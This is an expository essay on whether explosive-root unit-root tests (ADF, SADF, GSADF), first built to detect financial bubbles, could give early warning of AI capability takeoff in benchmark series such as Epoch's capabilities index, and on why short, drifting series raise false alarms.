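# Explosive-root tests as an early warning of AI takeoff: what they detect in benchmark series and why short series raise false alarms

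## What an explosive root is and what a takeoff alarm would need to detect

A unit-root test is a statistical test of whether a shock to a series of numbers fades, stays for good, or grows. Economists have run such tests since the 1970s, mostly on figures like national output. They later built a right-tailed version to detect speculative bubbles, in which a price grows in proportion to the level it has already reached. The same test could in principle be run on measures of AI capability to give early warning of a takeoff, a period when AI progress speeds up and keeps speeding up. This use is a proposal that nobody appears to have published as of December 2026.

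A recent case shows the need for such a test. The research group Epoch AI estimates model capability on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from scores on many benchmarks. Its analysts found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Their line reaches 168.0 on November 12, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.05. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) put its score at 174.

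That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. It is also right at the upper end of the line's interval, which one new record in twenty would exceed even if nothing had changed. The comparison is rough because Epoch re-estimates the index as results come in and drew the line from September's scores. The gap could mean that takeoff has begun, or it could be noise.

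### The Dickey-Fuller regression

The test starts from a regression that explains each change in a series by the level from which the change began:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value at step t, Δyₜ is the change from the previous step, α is a constant, and εₜ is an unpredictable shock. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) adds a few earlier changes to the right-hand side to absorb short-run momentum, which makes this the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) regression. Adding yₜ₋₁ to both sides of the original equation gives yₜ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ρ = 1 + β. How the series behaves depends on whether ρ, the autoregressive coefficient, is below 1, equal to 1 or above 1.

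The figures below are an invented illustration without shocks. The constants differ so that all the paths take the same first step.

| ρ | α | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

With ρ at 0.8, the steps shrink and the series settles toward 20. With ρ at 1, the series has a unit root and gains the same 2 points every time. This constant gain is called the drift. The name "unit root" comes from algebra. *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the polynomial behind the series has the root 1/ρ, which equals 1 exactly when ρ does. With ρ at 1.2, the series has an explosive root, meaning that each step is a fifth of the level already reached, so the steps grow as the series rises.

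The effect of a shock also depends on ρ. If an unusually good model adds one extra point at the start, then after five steps that point shrinks to 0.33 with ρ at 0.8, stays at 1 with a unit root, and grows to 2.5 with ρ at 1.2. Under a unit root, one unusually good release therefore raises the whole future path by a fixed amount without changing the speed of progress. Explosive roots just above 1 are hard to distinguish from a unit root. With ρ at 1.02, the extra point grows only to 1.10 after five steps, and ordinary noise would hide the difference.

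The regression's β does not depend on an index's zero or unit, which suits AI indices well. The ECI has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Adding 100 to every score, or doubling every score, would change α but not β. Taking logarithms does change β, so a series can have an explosive root on one scale and a plain unit root on another.

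### The t-ratio, false alarms and missed takeoffs

An analyst has to estimate β from noisy data. The t-ratio divides that estimate by its standard error, the typical size of the estimation error. An estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 gives a t-ratio of 2.5. With a standard error of 0.10, the t-ratio is 0.5, which is much weaker evidence for the same apparent growth. The ADF statistic is this t-ratio in the ADF regression.

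The test compares the statistic with a critical value, the level it must exceed before the test rejects the unit root. The bell curve is a poor guide to that value because, when a series has a unit root and no drift, least squares tends to underestimate ρ and most t-ratios come out negative. In the standard Dickey-Fuller tables for long series, 95% of t-ratios fall below about −0.08, so even a t-ratio of 0.5 would count as a rejection. Drift changes the critical value, and Skrobotov (2022), in a review of the field titled *Testing for explosive bubbles*, passes on the advice to use separate values for weak and strong drift.

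Only a large positive t-ratio matters for an alarm. Economists usually look for a strongly negative one, which is evidence that ρ is below 1 and shocks fade. On a capability series, that would point to scores levelling off or scattering around a fixed level. A right-tailed test ignores such evidence and rejects a unit root only on evidence that ρ is above 1. Baum and Otero (2021), in *Unit-root tests for explosive behavior*, trace the right-tailed test to Dickey and Fuller's 1979 paper. The newer variants SADF and GSADF repeat the regression over many stretches of the series and keep the largest t-ratio, since an explosive episode may fill only part of the record.

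Two probabilities describe how well any such test works. Size is the probability that the test rejects when nothing explosive is happening. If a computer generates 1,000 series that gain two points a step on average, plus noise, a test that rejects on 50 of them has a size of 5%. A test that rejects on 200 has a size of 20%, even if the analyst picked a critical value labelled 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects when an explosive episode is under way. If the computer generates another 1,000 series in which each of the last ten steps raises the level by 5%, a test that rejects on 300 of them has a power of 30% and misses the other 700 episodes.

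Phillips and colleagues want a warning system for central banks to have both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate, because false alarms prompt needless policy and missed events delay necessary policy. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare the event is. Suppose the test has the invented 5% size and 30% power used above, and takeoff is under way on 50 of the 1,000 occasions when someone runs it. The test then detects takeoff on 15 of those 50 occasions and raises about 48 false alarms on the other 950, so only about one alarm in four is real.

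### Four paths that look alike at first

Whether an alarm is false depends on what it is meant to detect. Here, takeoff onset means the date from which the growth rate of AI capability, measured in points gained per unit of time on the chosen scale, keeps rising. A one-time increase to a faster but steady rate does not count, however large.

The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how little the early data may reveal.

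| Path | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Takeoff onset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line with noise | 10.1 | 14.6 | 21.1 | 29.3 | 35.1 | 40.6 | No |
| Line whose slope rises once | 10 | 15 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 45.5 | No |
| Quadratic | 10 | 14.5 | 21 | 29.5 | 40 | 52.5 | Yes |
| Explosive | 10 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 29.9 | 43.0 | 61.9 | Yes |

The steady line gains 3.2 points a step, with noise of about a point either way. The line with one change of slope gains 2.5 points a step until step 3, then 4 points a step. On the quadratic path each step is half a point larger than the one before, while the explosive path grows by 20% a step. Through step 6 all four stay within a point of one another. By step 10 the explosive path is 21 points above the steady line, but that is too late for an early warning.

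The quadratic's growth rate never stops rising, so it counts as takeoff onset. But it has no explosive root, because its steps grow by a fixed amount and eventually shrink as a share of the level. An explosive-root test therefore has a narrower target than takeoff as defined here. The test may well reject on a quadratic anyway, because larger steps go with higher levels. But that is also true after a single change of slope, where a rejection would be a false alarm.

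"Steady" growth also comes in two forms, and MathWorks' *Unit Root Nonstationarity* gives formulas for both. In the first, scores scatter around a fixed line (yₜ = c + δt + noise). In the second, the series has a unit root with drift (Δyₜ = δ + noise), so a lead over the line persists. Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above a line that climbs 14 points a year. The best guess for the frontier a year later is 182 if scores scatter around the line and 188 if the series has a unit root with drift, but progress has not accelerated in either case.

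Real data leave the same ambiguity. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it with 50% success. A forum analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted linear, quadratic and power-law trends to METR's results, which do not settle which curve is right. The linear trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, with 95% intervals that overlap from March to October 2028. For a horizon of 125 years, the central dates are July 2032 and December 2029, about two and a half years apart.

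Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, predicted scores left out of the fit. On three of four capability measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine the precise growth rate.

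### What the data look like

Unlike share prices, which are recorded every trading day, capability scores appear only when a company releases a model and someone tests it. Most of those models are irrelevant to detecting takeoff, since a small, cheap model released today may score below last year's best. Analysts therefore usually use the frontier series, which records the best score any model has achieved up to each date. The series rises only when a new model beats every earlier one.

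A frontier series includes only record-setting models, which leaves out most of the data. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists more than 200 models released since early 2023, but only 18 of them set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026. The gaps between records range from 16 to 352 days, and the gains range from 0.29 points, when GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5, to 6.64 points, when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro's own 90% interval is more than three points wide, so measurement error alone could determine whether some models appear in the series. The regression also assumes shocks of either sign, but a frontier series never falls because models that score below the record are left out.

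The regression also needs a definition of a step, and releases do not supply a natural one. Suppose an analyst treats each record as one step. If companies go from setting seven records a year to setting 14, each worth 2 points, progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. But every Δyₜ is still 2, so the regression does not detect the change. Monthly steps avoid this problem, but they make the sample look more than twice as large as it is, because the 40 months from March 2023 to June 2026 contain 18 new scores and 22 repeats of the previous score.

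In its April report, Epoch AI also tried drawing straight lines between consecutive records, so that a faster release schedule would not by itself look like faster progress. This works for studying the past, but a live alarm would have no line after the latest record until the next one is set.

Benchmarks measure capability imperfectly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still defends benchmark scores as the only workable basis at present for measuring the speed of progress objectively, because such a measure has to track the rate of change but need not get the level right. This seems correct unless companies start to train harder for the benchmarks in the index, which would make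 the measured rate wrong too.

### The closest published work

Skrobotov's review covers applications of explosive-root tests to shares, cryptocurrencies, housing, commodities, exchange rates, art, the ratio of US debt to output, European sovereign credit risk and the Yugoslav hyperinflation. None concerns the performance of a technology. Two more recent papers do concern AI, but they deal with its share prices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) proposes SADF and GSADF for AI stocks and valuation ratios, and *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) proves that GSADF rejects too often when the technology behind a company improves along an upward-bending curve.

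For an investor, such a rejection is a false alarm because the price has a sound reason to rise. A takeoff alarm is meant to detect the upward bend in a capability series, so this objection from finance mostly does not apply.

The closest equivalent on benchmark data is a test for a break in trend. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 20 models design machine-learning experiments while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. They measured how much less computing time a model needed than a human expert to reach the same score. They then scanned the release dates for a Chow break, a date at which two separate trend lines fit much better than one. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterward (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

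Under the definition above, that is a line whose slope rose once, so it would not count as takeoff onset unless the doubling time kept shrinking. A second measure from the same experiments, the final score regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months with no break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a detector for Epoch's index, but calls it ad hoc and suggests borrowing methods from time-series statistics or sequential testing.

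## Share prices, the long series for which the tests were built

Economists built these tests for share prices because theory predicts an explosive root in them. Fan (2022) explains the reasoning in *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ*. A share's fundamental value is what its future dividends are worth today. An investor may sensibly pay more than that in the hope of selling at a higher price, but the excess has to grow at the rate of interest, since otherwise a safe bond would pay better. At 5% a year, the autoregressive coefficient is 1.05, so an excess of $10 must become $10.50 after one year and $16.29 after ten. No comparable theory specifies what shape a takeoff would have on a benchmark scale.

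### Why tests on the whole record missed bubbles

In 1988 the economists Diba and Grossman looked for this kind of growth in the whole record of share prices at once. Dividends behave roughly like a unit-root series, so their changes scatter around a fixed level. The same should hold for prices unless there is a bubble, in which case the changes in price would keep growing, and so would the changes in those changes. Diba and Grossman found that both series had unit roots and moved together over the long run, and concluded that there was no bubble.

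Diba and Grossman had a theoretical reason to expect a bubble to show up in the full record. They argued that a bubble must exist from the first day of trading and cannot restart once it has burst completely. Evans objected in 1991 that a bubble could shrink to a small positive size and then grow again, in which case each crash would look like a return to normal.

A single crash can hide explosive growth from a regression on the whole series. The path in the earlier illustration climbs from 10 to 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7, and a regression on those five values gives a β of 0.2. If the next value is 10 again, the only fall follows the highest level, and β drops to −1.0. That β would suggest a series that returns quickly to its average, even though this one grew explosively in four of its five steps.

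A frontier series never falls, so crashes of this kind cannot hide a takeoff in it, though a long steady stretch beforehand still could.

### Growing samples and the 1990s Nasdaq

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, avoided the problem by running the regression on many samples, all starting at the first observation. The first sample contains only a minimum window of data, and each later sample adds one observation until the last covers the whole record. Each sample gives an ADF statistic, and the largest of these is the SADF. A sample that ends near a bubble's peak can therefore produce a high statistic, whatever happens afterward.

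The same sequence of statistics dates the bubble. The bubble starts at the first observation where the ADF statistic exceeds its critical value and ends at the next observation where it falls back below that value. It must also last longer than the logarithm of the sample size, which rules out blips.

The method dated the start of the bubble in the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, to mid-1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. Phillips and colleagues point out that he could have based this remark on evidence if someone had run the test at the time.

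Other researchers get quite different dates. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, date the start of the bubble to April 1995, using a version of the test that allows for changing volatility. Cuñado and colleagues, whose work Fan reviews, found evidence of a bubble in weekly data only after June 1998. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* flags a single month in 1996 and then nothing until November 1999, four months before the market peaked.

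Some of this spread comes from the choice of measure for fundamental value. The 2011 study used the dividends on the index, but 72% of the Nasdaq shares in Fan's sample, and 91% of those in information technology, paid no dividend. Fan argues that using dividends biases the test toward finding a bubble, because it treats those companies as if they had no fundamental value. Fan tested shares individually and found several overlapping episodes instead of a single bubble, with two separate starting dates for internet companies.

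So estimates of when one of the most studied bubbles began differ by more than four years, even though the series has hundreds of monthly observations. I expect dates from a capability series with 18 records to be much less reliable.

### Letting both ends of the sample move

An early crash still distorts every later sample that starts at the first observation. Phillips and colleagues proved that when a long bubble comes before a shorter one, the growing-sample method detects the first but misses the second, even with unlimited data. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015), the journal version of their 2013 working paper, therefore varies the start of the sample as well as the end.

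The table below gives invented ADF statistics for a series of eight observations and a minimum window of six.

| Sample ends at | Starts at 1 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 3 | BSADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.2 | – | – | −1.2 |
| 7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The BSADF for a given end date is the largest statistic in that date's row. The SADF is 0.4, the largest statistic in the column of samples that start at observation 1. The GSADF is 1.9, the largest in the whole table.

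The newer dating rule compares the BSADF with a critical value at each end date. With an invented critical value of 1.5, the episode starts at observation 8, where the sample with the largest test statistic ends, although that sample begins at observation 3. The rule therefore gives the date when the evidence became strong enough, which may be some time after the growth began. The episode ends when the BSADF next falls below its critical value, provided that a minimum duration set by the analyst has passed.

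Moving both ends of the window requires many more regressions. With 40 monthly observations and a 12-month minimum window, the SADF takes the largest of 29 statistics and the GSADF the largest of 435. The more samples an analyst searches, the higher the largest statistic will be by chance, so the critical values have to rise too. The 5% critical value is about −0.08 for a single regression. For 100 observations and a minimum window of 40, Phillips and colleagues give 1.05 for the SADF and 1.48 for the GSADF.

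The tests' critical values come from 5,000 simulated series with a unit root and almost no drift. Over 100 observations, the drift adds only one unit in total, while shocks with a standard deviation of 1 typically move the series by about 10. Such a small drift suits share prices better than a capability index that climbs 14 points a year.

The minimum window is also a problem, because the 40 months of ECI records would fill exactly one 40-observation window, and neither its start nor its end could move. Phillips and colleagues later recommended a minimum window equal to a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, where T is the number of observations. That gives 12 months out of 40, or 8 records out of 18, which is very little data for a regression.

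### The S&P 500 since 1871

Phillips and colleagues applied both tests to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 1871 to December 2010. They divided the index by its dividends, so that a price rise matched by higher dividends would not raise the ratio. The series had 1,680 monthly observations, and the shortest window was 36 months.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | 1% critical value |
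|---|---|---|---|
| SADF | 3.30 | 1.70 | 2.17 |
| GSADF | 4.21 | 2.80 | 3.31 |

Both tests easily reject the unit root, and they still do so at the 5% level when the regression includes three earlier changes. The largest GSADF statistic came from the 279-month sample from April 1976 to June 1999, which is about seven times as long as the whole ECI record.

The BSADF picked out these episodes after 1900 that lasted at least half a year:

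| Episode | Dates |
|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 – February 1908 |
| Crash of 1917 | August 1917 – April 1918 |
| Great crash | November 1928 – September 1929 |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 – April 1956 |
| Black Monday | March 1986 – September 1987 |
| Dot-com bubble | July 1995 – August 2001 |
| Subprime mortgage crisis | October 2008 – April 2009 |

The growing-sample method found only two episodes in the record, one in 1879–80 and the dot-com bubble. It dated the start of the dot-com bubble to July 1997, two years later than the BSADF did.

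Some of the alarms are useful early warnings. The alarm before the great crash began in November 1928, almost a year ahead, and the one before Black Monday began 19 months ahead. But the test also flagged two collapses, the panic of 1907 and the subprime crisis. A fall that speeds up as the level drops also produces a positive β, because the largest falls occur at the lowest levels. So anyone using the test on a series that can go down has to check which way it was moving.

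The list also looks more impressive than it should, because the researchers applied a 5% critical value to each date separately. Over 1,645 monthly checks, about 82 would exceed it by chance even if the ratio never became explosive. These false alarms would tend to cluster, since neighboring samples share most of their data. There are also so many famous crises that one is fairly easy to find near any cluster.

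### How often the tests detect a bubble

To measure the tests' power, Phillips and colleagues simulated prices containing the kind of bubble that Evans described. In the yearly version, a small bubble grows by about 5% a step. Once it passes a threshold, it grows by up to 24% a step but has a 15% chance of bursting at each step. A burst bubble shrinks to a small size and starts growing again. The monthly version uses a lower interest rate and less volatile dividends.

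All the results below use a minimum window of 40 observations and the 5% critical values shown.

| Observations | Critical value, SADF / GSADF | Power on yearly settings, SADF / GSADF | Power on monthly settings, SADF / GSADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 / 1.48 | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
| 200 | 1.30 / 1.88 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.83 |
| 400 | 1.50 / 2.21 | not reported | 0.83 / 0.98 |

The GSADF test detects bubbles in almost every series of 400 observations. With 100 observations and the yearly settings, it finds none in more than half of the series, even though a typical series has room for four or five. A takeoff would be a single episode in a series with far fewer observations.

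A second simulation gives much more encouraging results. Here each series has 100 observations, starts at 100 and follows a unit root without drift, with shocks that have a standard deviation of 6.79. Partway through, the autoregressive coefficient rises to about 1.063 for 10, 15 or 20 steps, and then the series drops back to roughly where the bubble began. The minimum window is 12 observations. When the bubble starts at observation 40, the methods flag these shares of the series:

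| Length of bubble | Growing samples | BSADF | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 15 steps | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 steps | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The 81% detection rate for a bubble of only ten observations is less promising for AI data than it sounds, because most of it probably comes from a sudden jump in slope. Before the bubble, the series gains nothing on average. If it is still near 100 when the bubble starts, it rises 6.3 points at the first step and 10.9 at the tenth. The gains keep growing, as they would in a takeoff, but only after the initial jump from zero to 6.3.

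By a rough calculation, the average gain during the bubble is 8.4 points a step, about four standard errors above zero. The increase in the gains from the first step to the tenth, which distinguishes an explosive path from a straight line, is only about 0.7 standard errors from zero. An analyst who saw only those ten steps could not tell whether the series was accelerating.

The CUSUM column supports this reading. A CUSUM test adds up the changes in a series since a training period and raises an alarm when the total is too large for a series without drift. It responds to any sustained rise, straight or curved, yet it does almost as well as the BSADF on short bubbles and equally well on longer ones.

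The 81% is also somewhat inflated. As with the S&P 500, the 5% critical value applies to each date separately, so the test would flag some series even if they contained no bubble. In the series it flagged, the BSADF found an average of 1.24 bubbles, although each series contained exactly one.

### Explosive fundamentals and AI shares

Fan warns that explosive dividends would also make prices explosive, and Phillips and colleagues accept that changes in the rate at which investors discount future income can do so temporarily. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* notes that the tests can identify explosive prices without proving that investors are irrational.

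*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* measures how serious this problem could be. In its simulations, a new technology gives dividend growth a boost that rises to a peak and then fades. Investors anticipate this and price the shares correctly, so there is no bubble. The GSADF test, run at a nominal 5% level, still rejects in 93% of the simulated log-price series, even with a linear trend removed. For the price-dividend ratio, it rejects in 100%.

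The paper shows mathematically that the signal in the price-dividend ratio comes from curvature. If the ratio rose in a straight line throughout a sample, β would tend to zero, so a capability series that rises steadily is less likely to raise a false alarm. But a single change of slope also counts as curvature, and the GSADF searches every allowed sample for the strongest sign of it.

The simulated boost also eventually fades. An alarm could therefore correctly signal rising growth in a capability series that is in the first half of an S-curve and will later slow down.

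The results for actual AI shares depend heavily on the details of the test. The same paper tested the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq from 1975 to 2025 and found no explosive episode in the AI years. It reports that Basele, Phillips and Shi had found explosive behavior in 2025 when they tested the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large US technology companies.

The Nasdaq result also shows how a longer record can change the test's outcome. On data up to 2005, the GSADF statistic is 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175. Adding 20 years of data leaves the statistic unchanged, because the largest value still comes from the dot-com years. But the critical value rises to 2.239, so the test no longer rejects at the 5% level.

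Among the Magnificent Seven, the ordinary test flags Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia, with a GSADF statistic of 4.155 for Nvidia. Subtracting the part of each price that revenue and research spending would predict removed the signal for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, but left it for Tesla and produced a new one for Apple. For the Nasdaq as a whole, a similar adjustment based on productivity, technology investment and patents lowered the statistic for 2006–2025 to −0.275. This does not rule out a bubble, because a boom in share prices can fund more investment and patents, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the bubble as well.

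Sarkar and Wells tested the daily share prices of 12 companies exposed to AI. For 2022–2026, the growing-sample test of 2011 flagged 11 of the 12. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, flagged six, including Alphabet, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. For 2018–2020, the older test flagged 10 of 11 companies, and the newer one flagged only Tesla. They found no exuberance in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

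They blame the difference on volatility, since a burst of large price swings can look like explosive growth. That may be right, but the two methods also use very different critical values. They use log(n)/10, where n is the number of observations, and they say the older method uses log(log n)/100. For 1,000 trading days, those values are 0.69 and 0.02, so the older test would flag many more shares even if volatility never changed.

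## A short series that rises steadily

The standard critical values are meant for series with far less drift and far more observations than capability indices have. A series with a unit root, steady drift and 20 to 100 observations shows how this affects the tests. It has no explosive period, so any rejection of the unit-root null hypothesis is a false alarm.

### How drift changes the critical values

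After T steps, a drift of δ per step has raised the series by δT, while shocks with standard deviation σ have typically moved it up or down by about σ√T. The drift ratio is the first amount divided by the second, δ√T/σ.

When this ratio is large, the series is nearly a straight line, so regressing its changes on its level is almost the same as regressing them on the date. The changes do not depend on the date, so the t-ratio follows a normal distribution centered on zero. *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2014) proves this.

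The standard 5% cutoff for a single ADF statistic is about −0.08, and 53% of a bell curve lies above that value. An analyst who uses this cutoff on a series with strong drift will therefore get a false alarm more than half the time. Any cutoff between −0.1 and 0 gives a false-alarm rate between 50% and 54%.

Real series do not quite reach that limit. Suppose an index gains an average of 1.2 points a month, which is close to the recent pace of the ECI, with shocks that have a standard deviation of 1.5. That standard deviation is a guess for a frontier series that stands still in many months and then jumps by several points. The false-alarm rates below are approximate and assume that a drift ratio of c shifts the bell curve down by about 1.7/c.

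| Months of data | Drift ratio | False-alarm rate at a cutoff of −0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | about 35% |
| 36 | 4.8 | about 40% |
| 100 | 8.0 | about 45% |

So more data makes this particular error worse, because drift accumulates faster than noise.

The SADF has the same problem. Phillips and colleagues write the drift as T^(−η), in units where the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, so η determines its strength. If η is above 0.5, noise dominates in long series and the usual critical values apply. If η is below 0.5, drift dominates and the critical values are much higher. At exactly 0.5, the distribution also depends on σ, so no single table of critical values covers that case.

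The next table converts their settings into drift per step, for 100 observations and a minimum window of 40. The last column gives the SADF's power to detect an episode in which the series grows by 6.3% a step for ten steps and then falls back over the next five.

| Drift per step, as a multiple of σ | Drift ratio | 5% critical value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 or less | 0.6 or less | 1.20 | 51% |
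| 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.57 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.22 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.62 | 13% |

By a rough calculation from the same theory, the test statistic for a series with very strong drift would exceed the critical value of 1.20 close to half the time. Raising the critical value to 2.62 fixes the false alarms, but the test then misses 87% of the episodes instead of 49%.

The simulated series in the last column have almost no drift, so power falls because the test uses a higher critical value than is necessary for them. Power could be higher or lower on a series that rises steadily before it becomes explosive, which is the case that matters for AI.

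### Which critical value applies

Phillips and colleagues recommend the critical values for weak drift, because these give the most power and suit most financial series. They also suggest checking whether the result holds under other assumptions about drift.

The assumed strength of the drift can change the test's result. In one of their examples, the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq from February 1973 to July 2009, the SADF is 2.56. The 5% critical value is 1.54 with weak drift, and rises to 1.90, 2.59 and 2.92 as the drift gets stronger. The test therefore finds a bubble under the two weaker assumptions but not the two stronger ones.

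The researchers reject the strongest assumption because it would imply an average return of 100% on the Nasdaq. Rejecting it is sensible for share prices, but the illustrative index above has a monthly drift of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the shocks, which is close to the case they rule out.

Their housing data are closer in length to a capability series, with 96 quarterly observations from 1987 to 2011. The statistic for Australia's ratio of house prices to income is 1.23, just above the weak-drift critical value of 1.20, but even the mildest increase in drift raises that critical value to 1.59. New Zealand's statistic is 4.62, which exceeds the 1% critical value under every assumption. On an AI index, a result like New Zealand's would be convincing, but one like Australia's should not raise an alarm.

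An analyst who estimates the drift can pick the matching critical value only approximately. The drift ratio is the average gain divided by its standard error, so any estimate of it is uncertain by about 2 in either direction. For the 36-month index, an estimate of 4.8 is compatible with true values from about 2.8 to 6.8, and the critical value in the table changes by about half a point over that range.

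Phillips and colleagues offer an estimator for η. Skrobotov found no study of how well it performs in finite samples, and warns that its bias there may be large.

The drift ratio also differs between windows of the same series. In the illustrative index, it is 4.8 for all 36 months but only 2.7 for an 11-month window. Drift inflates the t-ratios from long windows more than those from short ones, but the GSADF compares them without correcting for this.

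### Constants and trends

Some of the trouble with drift depends on whether the regression includes only the level, the level and a constant, or the level, a constant and a trend.

Without a constant, the regression can fit a steady gain only as a percentage of the level. If the index is near 150 and gains 1.2 points a month, the estimated β will be about 0.008. Its t-ratio will be close to the drift ratio, which is 4.8 after 36 months. The test would almost always report an explosive root in a series that has none. The result would also depend on where the index's zero was set, which is arbitrary.

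A constant removes this error by allowing the same gain at every level. Adding a trend as well lets the expected gain change steadily with the date:

Δyₜ = α + γt + βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Including a trend in the test regression is attractive for capability data because the distribution of the t-ratio then no longer depends on the drift. The same critical values would work for indices that rise slowly or quickly. Diba and Grossman included a trend in their 1988 test.

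Phillips and colleagues advise against this because they consider the path of an explosive process with its own constant or trend unrealistic for an economic series. I find this argument less persuasive for a capability index, whose zero is arbitrary. If the index's distance from a starting point other than zero grows by a fixed percentage, the equation for the index needs a constant.

The stronger reason to leave out the trend is that including it sharply reduces the test's power in short series. Phillips and colleagues do not quantify the loss, but a rough calculation gives a sense of its size. Suppose takeoff begins in the illustrative index, and each month's gain is 10% larger than the last. After ten months, the gain has risen from 1.2 to 3.1 points a month.

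Those ten months raise the expected t-ratio by about 1.3 when the regression includes only a constant, but by only about 0.3 when it also includes a trend. A straight line accounts for almost 99% of the variation in the level over those months, so the regression can hardly distinguish gains that grow with the level from gains that grow with the date.

For the data available now, the best choice is therefore a constant without a trend, along with critical values that allow for the drift.

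### The minimum window

The recommended minimum window takes up a larger share of a short series than of a long one:

| Observations | Minimum window | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 37% |
| 36 | 11 | 31% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% |

This is a reasonable compromise, because a regression on five or six observations is close to useless. But if a takeoff is shorter than the minimum window, every window that includes it also includes months of steady growth.

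The next table continues the example in which gains grow by 10% a month. It shows roughly how much the takeoff raises the expected t-ratio in the latest 11-month window and in the full 36-month record.

| Months since onset | Latest monthly gain | 11-month window | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Five months into the takeoff, the full record dilutes it slightly more than the short window does. After ten months, the full record is better because the steady months provide a baseline that makes the recent gains stand out. Reducing the minimum window to only the five months of takeoff would raise the t-ratio by only about 0.3. There are too few observations to separate the acceleration from the noise, whichever window the analyst uses.

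Even with a perfectly calibrated critical value and the better of the two windows, the chance of an alarm would be about 12% after five months and 45% after ten. By then the index would be rising two and a half times as fast as before.

These figures assume that the analyst picks one window in advance. The GSADF test would search 351 windows here, which raises its critical value. A frontier series has no crashes to work around, so I would start with a single test on all 36 months and use moving windows only as a check.

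### Why the estimated root is too low

Short samples also distort the estimate of the root. If a series moves one point up or down with equal probability and an analyst sees three steps, there are eight equally likely paths. The estimated β is 0 on two of them, −1 on four and −2 on the other two. The true β is 0, but the estimates average −1 and none is positive.

This happens because the regression measures levels against the sample's own average. A level well above that average is usually followed by a fall, since another rise would have pulled the average up closer to that level. In the regression estimate, this pattern looks like a tendency to return to the average, even if the series has none.

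The bias shrinks as the sample grows. For a long series without drift, the estimated root is too low by about 5.4/T on average, which would be 0.15 with 36 observations and 0.05 with 100. Either bias could hide a weakly explosive root, such as 1.02.

Econometricians have several corrections:

- Kaufmann and Kruse built a test on a bias-corrected estimate of the root in 2013, as Skrobotov notes.
- Tao and Yu considered indirect inference in 2020. This method simulates series with many different roots and picks the root whose typical estimate matches the one from the real data.
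- Sul, Phillips and Choi (2003), in *Prewhitening Bias in HAC Estimation*, recommend recursive demeaning for a related problem. This means subtracting from each value the average of the data up to that date, so that later shocks do not affect earlier values.

But a correction designed for a series without drift could make the estimate worse for a steadily rising series, because drift removes most of the bias. If every step in the three-step example is two points higher, so that the series gains either 1 or 3 points at each step, the average estimate of β becomes 0.03 and two of the eight paths give a positive value. For the illustrative 36-month index, the bias is only about −0.007, so adding back 0.15 would make an ordinary unit root look like a root of about 1.14.

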